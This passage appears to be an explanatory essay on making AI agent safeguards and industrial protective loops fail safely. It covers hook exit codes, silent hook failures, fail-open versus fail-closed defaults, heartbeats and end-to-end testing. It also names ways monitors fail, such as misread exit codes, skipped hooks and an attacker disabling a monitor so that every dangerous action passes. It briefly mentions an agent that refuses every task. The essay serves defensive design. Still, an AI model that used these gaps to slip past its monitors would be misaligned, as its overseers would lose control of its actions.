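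Anthropic's Claude Code uses the same two codes. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, points out that 1 is the conventional code for failure on Unix systems. A programmer who follows the convention can therefore write a check that finds a forbidden command but doesn't stop it. The detector works and the agent can block commands, but the detector returns 1 to signal a forbidden command and the agent doesn't treat 1 as an instruction to block.

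No output from a check can also mean that the check made no decision or never loaded. Anthropic explains that when a Claude Code hook ends normally without output, it has not approved the action, which then goes through the usual permission process. If one hook in a folder is malformed, GitHub's Copilot agent skips it, logs the error and loads the rest, according to GitHub's *hooks reference*. Unless somebody reads the log, the missing check looks the same as a check that found nothing.

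OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when review is unavailable. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second AI agent that reviews some of Codex's actions. If the review times out, Codex reports this separately from a refusal and sends the main agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

An agent should rarely have the same default for every action when no response arrives. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes, whether the action is reversible and what the agent can do. Designers could also use the stakes and reversibility to set the default. For example, an agent could keep reading harmless files but wait before it pays money, deletes data or sends a message.

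If a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions and is unavailable 1% of the time, failing open raises the share that gets through to only about 6%. But an attacker who can disable the monitor can raise it to 100%. If the system fails closed, the same attacker can halt the work instead, which is usually less harmful for a coding agent but may not be for a hospital's computers.

A system has to detect that messages have stopped before it can apply a default. A *heartbeat* is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. Suppose a monitor sends ten heartbeats a second and a robot stops after missing three in a row. The robot needs about 0.3 seconds to detect a dead link, and at 2 m/s it travels 0.6 m in that time.

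If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, the robot will stop for no reason about once a day. Stopping after a single missed heartbeat would mean more than 8,000 false stops a day. Waiting for four would reduce them to about three a year and add 0.2 m to the distance. (Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true numbers would probably be worse.)

Factories have long used a similar method. HSE recommends the 4–20 milliamp loop, in which a sensor sends 4 milliamps for its lowest reading and 20 for its highest, so a current of zero means a broken wire rather than a low reading.

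A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running, so a monitor with a blocked camera can keep sending normal heartbeats. It helps to include the time of the latest usable image in each heartbeat, or to feed the monitor a known hazard occasionally and check that the alarm arrives.

### Testing the loop as one

Industrial safety engineers test a protective system as a loop that runs from the sensor through the logic to the valve or switch that acts. HSE expects end-to-end tests at suitable intervals, under the conditions in which the system would have to act. The loop fails if any one of the three parts fails, so when the probabilities are small, engineers can simply add them:

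P(loop fails) ≈ P(sensor fails) + P(logic fails) + P(final element fails)

For a simple part, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* estimates each probability as the rate of dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests, because a hidden fault that appears at a random moment goes undetected for half that time on average.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. Three sensors measure pressure, and if two of them agree, the system closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The last column below assumes that sensors fail together more often and that yearly tests reveal only 90% of hidden sensor faults and 85% of hidden valve faults.

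| Part | Probability of failure, perfect tests | Probability of failure, more cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.000236 | 0.000676 |
| Logic | 0.0000019 | 0.0000026 |
| Valves | 0.00105 | 0.00271 |
| Whole loop | 0.00129 (1 in 777) | 0.00339 (1 in 295) |

The valves cause about four-fifths of the failures. Assuming perfect tests, the loop fails once in 777 demands. Flawless sensors would improve that only to about one in 950, while flawless valves would improve it to about one in 4,200. This fits HSE's warning that the part that acts is often the least reliable.

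Adding a person to the chain greatly changes its overall failure rate. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action is one in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care. If somebody had to close the valves by hand, the sensors' failure rate would hardly affect the total.

Testing one part more often has limited value. HSE describes a valve with a 3.2% chance of failing when needed, because the plant can test it fully only every four years. A partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because they cannot detect some faults. A company that tests its classifier every week and its fallback model once a year has the same problem.

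Tests also need to measure response time. Valve Magazine (2017) warns that otherwise a worn part may pass even though it has become too slow to prevent an accident.

Developers who report only a classifier's accuracy are giving the equivalent of the sensor's row alone. Liu and colleagues argue that tests of robot safeguards should measure more than the detection rate. They want researchers to report safety gain, intervention frequency, recovery success, the delay that a safeguard adds, and *clean task success*, meaning how often the robot still completes harmless tasks.

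Reporting only some measures can mislead. A robot that refused every task would have an excellent safety gain but no clean task success. OpenAI says that with Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. They help measure how often the system intervenes, but a careless reviewer could produce the same figures as a good one, so readers also need to know how many harmful actions it approved.

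None of the five measures requires testers to break the link between detector and responder. Rabanser and colleagues run a similar test on agents. They repeat an agent's tasks with tool timeouts and error messages, then divide the new success rate by the old one, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Testers could do the same to a safeguard by delaying its alarms, dropping them or shutting down the monitor. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% can still have a good average.

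### Rehearsing rare emergencies

One objection to testing the whole chain is that nobody can stage the emergencies that matter most. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* accepts this in part, because some tests would destroy equipment, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions, and others would expose workers to toxic materials or dangerous pressure. An AI company can't stage a real attack by one of its users either, and people who know they are in a drill may be calmer and quicker than in a real attack.

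But much of the hand-off can be tested without creating a real emergency. A phone call would have shown that Zurich's main lines were down on the night of the Überlingen collision. A calculation would have shown that Uber's emergency alarm left too little time to brake. A robotaxi company can simulate thousands of simultaneous requests for help, and an AI company can send its reviewers a fictitious threat at three in the morning and see who responds. Where a full test is too dangerous, HSE expects the company running the plant to explain how else it would find faults that appear only in an emergency.

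Liu and colleagues recommend testing robots in three stages, first in large numbers of simulations, then with real sensors, and then on a complete robot. The most dangerous tests should use low speed and force, soft targets and a separate emergency stop. Slow tests can miss problems that appear only at full speed, so engineers still have to calculate the stopping distance.

Drills are much better at finding a broken link than at proving that failures are rare. If 30 realistic drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row. For rates that low, designers have to estimate each part's failure rate separately and add them up, as in the pressure example, with an allowance for causes that could make several parts fail together.
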